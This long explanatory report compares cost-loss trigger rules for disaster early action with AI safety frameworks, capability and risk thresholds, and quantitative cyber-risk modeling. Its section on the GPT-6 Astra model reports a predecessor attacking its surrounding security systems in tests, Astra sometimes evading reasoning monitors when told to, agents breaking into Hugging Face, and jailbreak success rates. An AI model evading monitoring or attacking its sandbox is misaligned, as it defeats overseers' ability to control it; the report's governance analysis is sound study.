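Let C be the cost of the action, L the loss that it avoids if the event happens, and p the probability of the event. A town that acts pays C whether or not the event happens. A town that doesn't act suffers the avoidable loss L with probability p, so its expected loss is p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when:

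p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

p > C / L

Suppose a town can spend 20,000 on barriers that would prevent 100,000 of damage in a flood. The ratio of cost to avoidable loss (C / L) is 0.2, so the town should put up the barriers when the chance of a flood is above 20%.

If the forecasts are reliable, a flood follows one in five of those that give it a 20% chance, so four in five activations at exactly 20% will be false alarms. Over five such forecasts, the town spends 100,000 on barriers and avoids 100,000 of damage, so the false alarms don't show that it made a mistake. The table shows the results of 100 activations at different probabilities.

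| Chance of flood | Activations in vain | Total cost | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 2 million | 1 million | −1 million |
| 20% | 80 | 2 million | 2 million | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 million | 5 million | 3 million |
| 80% | 20 | 2 million | 8 million | 6 million |

A town with a 20% trigger also acts on forecasts of 50% and 80%, so fewer than four in five of its activations will be false alarms. Raising the trigger to 50% would reduce false alarms, but the town would then give up an expected gain of 20,000 each time it ignored a forecast of 40%.

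L is the loss that the action avoids, which may be much less than the total damage. If a flood would do 250,000 of damage and the barriers prevent 100,000 of it, the trigger is still 20%. A town that mistakenly used the total would set its trigger at 8% and lose money on average when it acted on flood probabilities between 8% and 20%.

The rule also fails if the forecast is unreliable. If floods follow only 10% of forecasts that give a 20% chance of flooding, the town loses an average of 10,000 each time it acts on such a forecast.

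Finally, the rule gives equal weight to money spent on protection and money lost. A family with only one cow may reasonably pay to move it at a lower probability of harm than the rule suggests, because the family can afford the move but not the loss of the cow.

The same calculation could apply to an AI model that finds and exploits software flaws. C might be the revenue the developer loses by delaying the release, and L the damage from attacks that software makers could prevent by fixing flaws during the delay. The developer can probably estimate C from its sales forecasts, but L is much harder to estimate.

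### Lead time and actions that cannot be undone

So far the town has had only one chance to act. In practice it can often wait for a better forecast, but waiting leaves less time to prevent damage.

Suppose the town can put up its barriers today, for 20,000, and avoid 100,000 of damage. If it waits two days, it will know for certain whether the flood is coming, but spending 20,000 then will avoid only 40,000. Acting today has an expected gain of 100,000p − 20,000. If the town waits, it spends money only when a flood is coming, and its expected gain is p × (40,000 − 20,000), or 20,000p. Acting today is better when:

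100,000p − 20,000 > 20,000p

This is true when p is above 25%, so the option to wait raises the trigger from 20% to 25%. The trigger would be about 67% if acting late could still avoid 90,000, and 20% if acting late could avoid nothing. Real forecasts are still uncertain two days later, which makes waiting less attractive than in this example.

It also matters whether the town can undo the action. Suppose it spends the 20,000 on hiring pumps and gets 15,000 back if no flood comes. A false alarm now costs only 5,000. The town gains 80,000 if it acts and the flood comes, so it should act when:

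80,000p > 5,000 × (1 − p)

The trigger falls to about 6%. Agencies can therefore take cheap, reversible steps on an uncertain forecast and wait until they are more confident before taking costly, irreversible ones, such as slaughtering livestock. Cash for poor households has a similar advantage. The Red Cross can't take it back after a false alarm, but the households can still use it.

Releasing an AI model is often irreversible. A developer can resume training after a pause or release a delayed model later, but it can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. A short delay can therefore be worthwhile even if the chance of serious harm is low, as long as the developer learns something useful in the meantime.

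A trigger has to leave enough time to act. If money takes seven days to arrive, as it did in Djibouti, a trigger based on a three-day forecast is useless to a society without its own reserves. In two of the three cases where a hazard followed the activation of a simplified protocol, the society had less time than it had planned for. IFRC calls these missed opportunities to protect people.

### Does acting early help?

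Some of the most direct evidence comes from a trial in Bangladesh. Shortly before the Brahmaputra flooded in 2017, the Bangladesh Red Crescent gave about $60 each, roughly a month's average salary, to 1,039 households. A later IFRC survey compared them with households that had not received the money. According to Devex, 40% fewer of the recipients lost livestock or had to sell it, and 50% fewer took out high-interest loans to cope with the flood. Recipients had used the money to buy fodder or move their animals to safer places.

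These are large differences, but the organization that ran the program also carried out the surveys. The result depends on how similar the two groups were before the flood. If recipients lived on slightly higher ground, for example, they might have lost fewer animals anyway. The percentages are also relative, so a 40% reduction could mean a fall from 50 households in every 100 to 30, or from five to three.

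The survey compared households that received cash with households that received none, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. To find that out, researchers would need a third group that received the same amount after the flood.

In 2020 four United Nations agencies and their Red Cross partners worked with Bangladesh's government to release money before the peak of another flood. The Climate Centre describes it as the first time that several agencies coordinated early action on a large scale. The effort showed that agencies could act together on a forecast, though measuring the benefit would again require comparing recipients with similar households that received no money or received it later.

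The Climate Centre cites four case studies by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in which each dollar spent on early action returned $2.50 to $7.20. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead*, a review of early warning and early action, also discusses evidence that acting early can improve people's food security.

How these returns affect a trigger depends on whether they include false alarms. If they count only cases where the disaster happens, the cost-loss rule gives a trigger probability of 40% for a return of $2.50 and about 14% for a return of $7.20. If they already average in false alarms, early action was worthwhile at the triggers the programs used.

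The number of people a program reached doesn't show how much it helped them. The simplified protocols had reached at least 176,736 people by June 2025, but 108,217 of them only received warnings through social media. The others received help such as cash, food or health services. IFRC didn't assess whether either group suffered less harm as a result, and notes that it has no systematic plan for finding out.

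Early action can be cheap, however. When the Bangladesh Red Crescent first activated its heatwave protocol, in 2024, it received just under 500,000 francs to help 124,000 people in Dhaka, according to the Climate Centre. That is about four francs per person. If the help prevented an average of 40 francs of harm per person in a severe heatwave, acting would be worthwhile whenever the probability of such a heatwave was above 10%.

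### False alarms and trust

In two of the five simplified activations, the forecast floods in Nepal and Djibouti never arrived. These false alarms are not evidence that the triggers were too low, since a trigger of 20% could produce false alarms more often than two times in five. Five cases are too few to judge any trigger.

The cost-loss rule assumes that a false alarm costs only the money spent on it. But people who have moved their animals for nothing may ignore the next warning. According to IFRC's review, the program's survival depends partly on keeping the trust of communities and partners after a false activation. The review doesn't measure how much trust they lose, and it couldn't show how people respond to repeated false alarms because each of the five protocols had activated only once.

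An agency can still include a guess in its calculation. Suppose each false alarm makes people less likely to heed later warnings, and this causes 10,000 of extra harm. The town with the flood barriers should then act when:

100,000p > 20,000 + 10,000 × (1 − p)

The trigger rises from 20% to about 27%. Missed disasters can also damage trust, as they did in Shanghai in 2013, when people complained that heavy-rain warnings had come too late. If lost trust adds 10,000 to the harm from a missed flood, the trigger falls to 25%. The effect on trust probably justifies only a modest change to the trigger, unless it is large compared with the flood damage.

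An agency can also try to reduce the harm from false alarms. It can tell people beforehand that it will act on a one-in-five chance, so that they expect most early activations to be in vain. It can also withdraw a warning quickly. Under the Common Alerting Protocol, a cancellation refers to the original message, so that telephone systems still delivering the alert can stop and road signs can return to normal. OASIS designed this for warnings sent in error, but an agency can also use it when a storm changes course.

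A false alarm may also leave people without protection from the next disaster. Until June 2025, a society that had activated its protocol had to submit a revised version before it could use the fund's early action money again. Since then, IFRC has allowed two activations before a revision. Mozambique's society activated its flood protocol in February 2025 and again that December.

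## First view: fix capability thresholds and safeguards in advance

Many AI companies try to plan for dangerous models in advance. They set a capability threshold before any of their models has reached it, then publish the threshold and the planned response in a policy usually called a safety framework. Twelve companies have published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organization that tests advanced models. Every policy that METR studied for the survey's first edition, in 2024, used capability thresholds.

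### Why measure capability?

The case for this view starts with what a developer can measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, compares three main options.

A compute threshold applies to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. It is easy to check, but it can miss a small model that a better training method has made dangerous, and it may include a very large model that has no dangerous abilities. Aviation regulators can set a risk threshold, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers lack such data, and their models may fail in ways nobody has seen.

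Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and developers can already test for it. The Frontier Model Forum admits that capability is an indirect proxy for risk, and that a threshold based on it alone can fail to account for how people will use a system. It still considers capability thresholds an effective compromise while risk remains hard to estimate.

Capability also comes early in the chain of causes. In the formula from disaster research, risk is zero if the hazard is zero. If a model cannot find or exploit software flaws, it cannot help criminals do so, no matter how many criminals there are or how poorly hospitals defend their networks. A developer can therefore dismiss the risk without estimating exposure or vulnerability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this an inability safety case. A safety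 case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. An inability safety case works only below the threshold. Once a model has the ability, the size of the risk depends on who can use it and against what.

Shah and colleagues also describe how to choose a threshold for misuse. Researchers first work out realistic ways someone could cause severe harm with a model, including who might attack, what they would do and how much damage to expect. The researchers then identify the abilities the attackers would need from the model, build test tasks that represent those abilities, and choose a score at which misuse becomes possible.

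For the model that exploits software flaws, researchers might conclude that a criminal gang could shut down many hospitals at once if the model wrote working exploits without expert help. They could then collect 50 flaws in similar software and set the threshold at 40 working exploits. They would estimate the harm only once, when choosing the threshold, so nobody would have to repeat the estimate for each new model.

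The other main argument is that society cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out which safeguards it needed. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare for a capability before they have clear evidence of it. Safeguards against biological or cyber attacks may also take a long time to build. If a threshold is set in advance, a developer knows when it will need them, and it is harder for the developer to decide, with a finished model and a launch date, that the model is safe enough after all.

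This approach depends on capabilities growing without very large jumps. If a model went from far below a threshold to far above it in one step, its developer would have no time to prepare. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume there will be no such jumps. They accept that progress may become very fast, but expect it to follow gradually from increases in computing power and research effort.

### Three company frameworks

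The table summarizes levels from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI rows cover cyber and biological capabilities but omit AI self-improvement, for which OpenAI also sets both levels.

| Level | Capability | Harm it stands for | Response |
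|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws; helps novices make known biological or chemical threats | Many more cyberattacks; more frequent biological or chemical terrorism | Security controls during development, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal; helps experts develop a highly dangerous new biological threat | Catastrophe caused by a single attacker; millions of deaths | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
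| Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2 | Helps with chemical or biological weapons (CB-2 concerns novel ones) | Attacks with such weapons | Safeguards and risk reports |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | Has the minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; less ability for society to manage AI | Security for model weights, and deployment safeguards supported by a safety case |

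OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented danger. For biology, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so help from newer AI models does not raise the baseline.

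In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower than the Critical ones and lead to proportionately lighter safeguards. They cover weapons, AI research, and misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intent. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to add protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary.

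Anthropic's original policy matched this view most closely. It required a set of mitigations for each capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the mitigations in place before reaching the next level, but it has since weakened that commitment.

The thresholds also change. In March 2025 Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. A company can therefore set a threshold before any model reaches it and still revise it as models get closer.

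Companies also disagree on which capabilities need a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy, if tests can measure it, and if older tools could not do the same. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, while Google DeepMind has a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The same persuasive model could therefore require safeguards under Google DeepMind's framework but not under OpenAI's.

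### Early-warning evaluations

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability just before a launch has little time to respond. Google DeepMind therefore runs early-warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. It also sets an alert threshold below that level to flag a model whose successors might reach it before the next full assessment.

Suppose a score of 80 on a set of hacking tasks corresponds to the critical level. Models gain about 4 points a month, the next assessment is three months away, and outsiders with better tools might get 5 more points out of a model than the company's testers can. The alert threshold should then be:

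80 − (4 × 3) − 5 = 63

If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the company can lower the alert threshold to 51, or keep it at 63 and test every six weeks. Google DeepMind allows for both kinds of adjustment. The alert also has to come early enough for the company to prepare its response. If the safeguards take six months to build, an alert three months ahead will probably delay the release.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may be to change the alert threshold. This makes sense if the test was too easy, but a company that raised the threshold every time a model reached it would never get a useful warning.

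OpenAI uses a similar two-stage process. It runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. It can then order a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and they give it the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because users may later find ways to improve its performance.

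Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind decides on the basis of a score alone. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Both companies therefore have more discretion than a Red Cross protocol allows.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold

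OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability had its first real test in August 2026, with a model much like the hypothetical one that finds and exploits software flaws. When OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had one. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* says the threshold had "remained theoretical".

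On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all uses in which Astra could take actions. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organizations.

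This finding was preliminary and did not classify the model as Critical, as Help Net Security noted in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. OpenAI acted before it was sure whether the model was Critical.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave some idea of the burden of such safeguards. The company's monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the monitoring detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

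It is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to this slowdown. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The restrictions on Astra after 7 August are better evidence of the threshold's effect, because OpenAI introduced them in direct response to its cyber evaluations.

In the same post OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework. The framework no longer suited the systems the company was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by mid-November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 18 November, describes the company's current practice, including new safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.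 In May the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. At that time OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by the company, gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

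In expert-led assessments, Astra also attacked a well-defended browser and operating system. It wrote a web page that could break out of the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. It combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

A model meets the threshold if it can exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help or, given a general instruction, carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets. The detailed results in the announcement cover only browser software and one operating system. OpenAI may have tested others, but these results alone do not establish that Astra can exploit flaws in many systems. The classification seems to have depended on expert judgment as well as scores, as the framework allows.

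### The safeguards for Astra

OpenAI wanted its safeguards to cover the risks that a criminal could use Astra for an attack and that Astra could attack something without authorization.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests as a safeguard against criminals. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. The refusal rate doesn't show how many attacks would succeed in practice, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other defenses, including software that looks for misuse and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky.

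OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to guard against unauthorized action. It gave both models, Sol and Astra, very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was also less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating. OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Even so, monitoring, one of the main safeguards, had become less reliable as the models became more capable.

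OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after classifying it and 27 days after the first announcement. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it within days. Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that these limits also hinder people who want to fix flaws.

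On 5 November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted security customers only. The company's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The first Critical model is on sale to the public with its cyber abilities restricted, while GPT-6 Cyber is available to a few professionals who need those abilities. The Critical rating meant that OpenAI had to control the danger, but the company still had to decide how.

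The Astra case is evidence that a threshold can make a company look for a danger and respond to it before release, but weaker evidence that the company can specify its safeguards in advance. In 2025 OpenAI's only instruction for the Critical level was to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it worked out many of the details in the weeks before launch. Google DeepMind likewise allows itself to choose specific mitigations when a model reaches a level, because it cannot always anticipate what future models will need. This flexibility is reasonable, since a safeguard designed in 2025 might have been obsolete by 2026, but it means that outsiders cannot tell from either framework whether the eventual safeguards will be enough.

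### How far do the frameworks connect capability to harm?

OpenAI explains its High threshold for cyber capability by arguing that a model that automates attackers' work would remove the bottlenecks they currently face, and that the resulting increase in attacks might upset the balance between attack and defense. This route to harm is plausible, but the framework does not include the estimates of exposure and vulnerability needed to conclude that it would cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

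The companies may do some of the reasoning privately. Before release, OpenAI requires an internal Safeguards Report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. Google DeepMind has developed specific scenarios for each of its risk areas. When it decides whether to release a model that could be misused, it considers how widely it will offer the model and how often similar harm has occurred. Both companies therefore consider exposure at some stage, even though their thresholds concern only capability.

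Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared all twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results for consistency.

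The table shows the results for five companies. The "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best commitment on each criterion from any of the twelve.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
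| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

In risk analysis, a company should state how much risk it will accept and explain why its capability thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that limit. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it will tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without making them measurable. Even a company that copied the best parts of every other framework would score only 39% in risk analysis, the lowest of any area. It would score 75% in governance, probably because companies can borrow those practices from other industries.

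Risk modeling, which sets out step by step how a hazard leads to harm, is the part of the assessment most relevant to the gap between capability and harm. Meta scored 41% on it, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways. Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to the capabilities that would enable them. No company published a probability or severity score for any of its scenarios.

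A good score on risk modeling does not imply good safeguards. xAI ranked second on risk modeling but scored only 5% on treating risks. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version. Its model Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capability.

### What the companies could reply

The first reply is that Stelling and colleagues scored documents and did not examine what companies do. They left out model reports and internal records, so a company with careful practices and a vague framework would score badly. OpenAI's evidence about Astra, for example, would not have counted, because the company published it outside the framework. A company may also score well for a detailed promise and then break it. The assessors note that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model, despite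 a commitment to share evaluation results.

This reply is a fair defense of the companies' conduct, but it weakens the case for frameworks as a public check. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a court would struggle to find a violation if the company wrote only that it "may consider" a step.

Companies can also object to the standard, since aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades. Stelling and colleagues agree that their criteria describe an aspiration. Scores also depend on which criteria are chosen. Meta finished just above Google DeepMind in this assessment, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. None of these objections explains the gap between the median of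 18% and the peer ceiling of 54%, because the ceiling consists entirely of commitments AI companies have already made.

Some of the scores are out of date. The assessors used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and finished before Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework. Google DeepMind's lower capability levels and Anthropic's rewritten policy could raise or lower the companies' scores.

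The most substantial reply is that nobody can yet put reliable numbers on these risks. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason to use capability thresholds. A company that invented a probability to satisfy an assessor would make its framework look more precise than it is. This could excuse the missing probabilities, but it is a weaker excuse for missing scenarios, since a company can describe who might attack, what they would need from a model and which defenses they would have to overcome without estimating how likely any of it is. Meta and xAI earned the two highest scores for risk modeling without publishing any probabilities.

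## Second view: estimate the risk and set thresholds from it

Koessler and colleagues, of GovAI, agree with the Frontier Model Forum that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, but think developers should make them anyway. In their view, a developer should first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work back to the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies setting capability thresholds seem to focus on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and less on how likely that harm is. This can make a capability threshold too strict, since the harm may never occur if attackers can't get the model or defenders are well prepared.

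Risk thresholds also let a company compare dangers in the same units. Suppose its cyber threshold allows $500 million of expected harm a year and its manipulation threshold allows $5 million. The company could probably prevent more harm by moving some of its safety budget from manipulation to cyber, but it can't see this from two lists of capabilities.

Like a capability threshold, a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to excuse a dangerous model later. Companies can choose which safeguards they use to meet the limit, so a regulator can impose one without writing today's methods into law. OpenAI worked out many of its safeguards for Astra in the weeks before launch, and a risk threshold would have given outsiders a standard for judging them.

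### How other industries set limits

Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely may occur at most once per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, but an airline industry with 10,000 aircraft always in the air would get there in about 11 years. The number of accidents the limit permits therefore depends on how much people fly.

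The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, a common rule requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

AI companies can't just copy these numbers, because industries disagree about how much risk is acceptable. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries. Maritime regulators did try to weigh risks against benefits. They used aviation to estimate how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death, and measured the benefit by company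 revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since it may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries.

How strict a limit is also depends on which risks it covers. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. An AI company with a single limit for all cyberattacks would have to divide it among the kinds of attack it studies and reserve some for the kinds it doesn't study.

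For dangers that existed before AI, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The baseline for measuring the increase is less clear. If a company could include the models it expects from competitors in the baseline, each company might behave recklessly because it expected the others to do so.

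Koessler and colleagues offer guidance on these choices without proposing a number for AI. They encourage companies to experiment with limits now but consider regulators the most legitimate people to set them.

### Why keep capability thresholds?

A company could use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk from each model before release and comparing it with the threshold. Other industries usually do this. Alternatively, the company could use the risk threshold to choose a capability threshold, then test each model against that.

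Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the second approach for now, because capability test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. They also want the limit to inform the capability threshold without determining it. For example, a company might keep a threshold that seems too high if it has good reason to distrust the estimate or the capability has large benefits.

Estimates can also inform a release decision without controlling it. If the estimated risk exceeds the limit, the company could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests with outside experts. Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates more weight as estimation becomes more reliable.

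### The six-step method

To use a risk threshold in either way, a company needs a risk model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a quantitative one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues work at SaferAI, as do Stelling and colleagues. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) worked with a larger group of experts to apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

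The method uses three kinds of parameter: how often someone starts an attack, the chance that every step of it succeeds, and the harm if it does. Multiplying them gives the expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The six steps are as follows.

1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories for cyberattacks allow about 560 combinations, so the researchers removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defense sites, and favored attacks that have been common in the past.

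2. Break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. For misuse, the researchers split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. A model might increase the first by tempting new people into crime and the second by letting existing criminals work faster.

3. Estimate the risk without AI, using incident reports, case studies and expert review. To check that reviewers would notice mistakes, the researchers gave one expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three, which is encouraging but is a test of only one person.

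4. Choose tests of AI capability that are relevant to each part. The researchers used benchmarks because they are cheap and anyone can run them on a new model. An experiment that measures how much a model helps real people would provide more direct evidence, but it is expensive and soon out of date.

5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score.

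6. Combine the answers, including the experts' uncertainty, into an estimate of the total risk.

In the second step, researchers have to decide how finely to divide an attack into steps. Small steps are easier to estimate and show where a model helps most. But a detailed list will leave out some routes an attacker could take, and experts may picture different attacks when they estimate different steps. The product of their estimates might then correspond to an attack that nobody would carry out.

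If an attack needs every step to succeed, the chance of success is the product of the steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If an attacker can try two independent ways in and needs only one to work, the model uses the chance that they don't both fail. With chances of 30% and 20%, this is:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%

### How experts turn a score into a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the fifth step on one part of an attack in an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked how likely a criminal group was to develop malicious software and install it on a large company's systems once it had tricked an employee into letting it in. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance at 25% without AI.

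The researchers measured AI capability with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions. The fastest human team's time on each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. They chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts to estimate the criminals' chance of success with a model that could solve that puzzle but no harder ones.

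The researchers invited 20 experts, and 11 accepted. Two of the 11 could not attend, two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. The results for the harder puzzles therefore depend on five people.

The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to make an estimate, discuss it and revise it. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion. The table shows the range of revised estimates for four of the puzzles.

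| Fastest human time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Overall, the experts estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. If the rest of the attack stayed the same, a rise from 25% to 50% would double the expected harm.

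The groups disagreed because they interpreted the puzzles differently. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles are isolated problems, whereas real attacks involve many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. More accurate scores on the same puzzles would not settle this. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that more closely resemble real attacks, including studies of how much a model helps people.

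The format may also have affected the answers. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some experts said this inclined them to raise their estimate each time. Some wanted to know how good the company's defenses were, which the scenario didn't specify.

The full method gives experts several weeks instead of two hours. For each parameter and score, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers, with help from people with strong forecasting records, and make a second estimate. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree.

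### Carrying the uncertainty through

It would be simple to multiply everyone's best guesses together, but the result could be too low. Suppose an expert thinks that an attack will most likely cost $1.5 million, but that the average could be as low as $0.5 million or as high as $10 million. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

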